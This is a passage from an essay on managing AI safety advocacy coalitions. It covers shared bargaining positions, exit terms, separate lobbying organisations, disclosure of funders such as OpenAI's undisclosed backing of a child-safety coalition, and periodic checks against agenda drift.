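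A coalition can find this out by asking each member which parts of its programme would be enough. Suppose senators responded to the Senate letter by offering binding standards and audits but insisted on overriding state laws. The signatories had called all three demands a minimum, which implies that they would refuse. Some AI safety organisations might privately prefer to accept, while child-safety groups would lose much more by accepting. The members could agree in advance to refuse together or to let each answer for itself. The choice affects their bargaining power, since a senator has little reason to improve an offer if some members have already said they would take it.

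### How members may leave

Members should agree on the terms of departure while they are on good terms. A simple rule would require a departing group to give its partners two days' notice before announcing publicly that it is leaving. The group could explain its own reasons but not reveal what others had said in confidence, and the coalition would remove the group's name from future material. The rule should also require a member to tell its partners if it has told a congressional office that it will not fight for the agreed text, because that member has left in practice.

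Cautious organisations are more willing to join a coalition they can easily leave, but easy exit also makes the coalition's promises less credible, as BP's departure from the US Climate Action Partnership showed. Members can respond by making concessions in stages, so that each side gives something up only when the other has done its part.

### Safeguards against agenda drift

Leicht recommends separate organisations. These would let safety advocates work with a union on one bill and a defence think tank on another, but each would need its own board, staff and donors. American tax law is another reason for separation, because it limits how much charities may lobby. That probably explains why Demand Progress signed the letter to Trump while its sister organisation, Demand Progress Action, signed the letter to the Senate about legislation.

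Partners also need to know who is paying. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse its proposals without telling them that OpenAI was behind it. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that organisers felt deceived when they found out and at least two groups withdrew. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, the newspaper described the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI, which had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure. If the invitation had named OpenAI, some groups would have refused, but those that joined would have had no reason to feel deceived.

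Disclosure has drawbacks for honest organisations too. It gives opponents a list of donors to attack, and some donors will give less, or nothing, if they are named. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other small groups that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company, because it suspected that competitors were funding them. Its lawyer said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Publishing donors' names in advance would leave less for an opponent to reveal, though it might not prevent a subpoena.

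Staff who know both AI safety and a partner's field can notice when the two sides use the same word differently. Someone who understood both child safety and frontier models would probably have asked why "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing" in the Pro-Human AI Declaration covers only chatbots. Few people have this knowledge, and an employee hired for good relations with a partner may become reluctant to say no to that partner.

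Advocates should also make only arguments they believe, which can mean refusing to sign a popular text. The letter to Trump referred to helping the government "maintain its lead over China in the AI race". An organisation that thinks the race itself is dangerous could ask the drafters to remove those words, or send the White House its own letter making the same request. Each letter would then have fewer signatures, but the organisation would not have to explain later why it had praised something it opposed.

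None of these habits will reveal drift unless somebody checks for it. An AI safety organisation could write down its aim when it enters an alliance and answer the same questions every three months:

- How much of the alliance's spending, and how many of its public statements, concerned the original measure?
- Would the organisation have supported each new position without this partner?
- If legislators passed only what the partners want, would the risk of catastrophe fall?

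The organisation should also decide in advance what it will do if the answer is bad. For example, if less than half of the spending went to the original measure for two quarters in a row, its board would have to vote on whether to stay in the alliance.

Humans First shows why allies have to write down their aim at the start. If the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the group, answered the question about new positions, the group's call for visa restrictions would fail. Amy Kremer might reply that a conservative group had always been free to want such restrictions. Without an agreed statement of purpose, an outsider cannot tell whether the group has moved away from its original aim or has simply started to act on its members' views.

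A written test can be too rigid, because an organisation may have good reason to change its priorities when it learns something new, such as what AI agents did at Hugging Face. It can amend its aim, but it should record the reason and the evidence so that its board can later tell whether it changed its mind or gave in to pressure from a partner.
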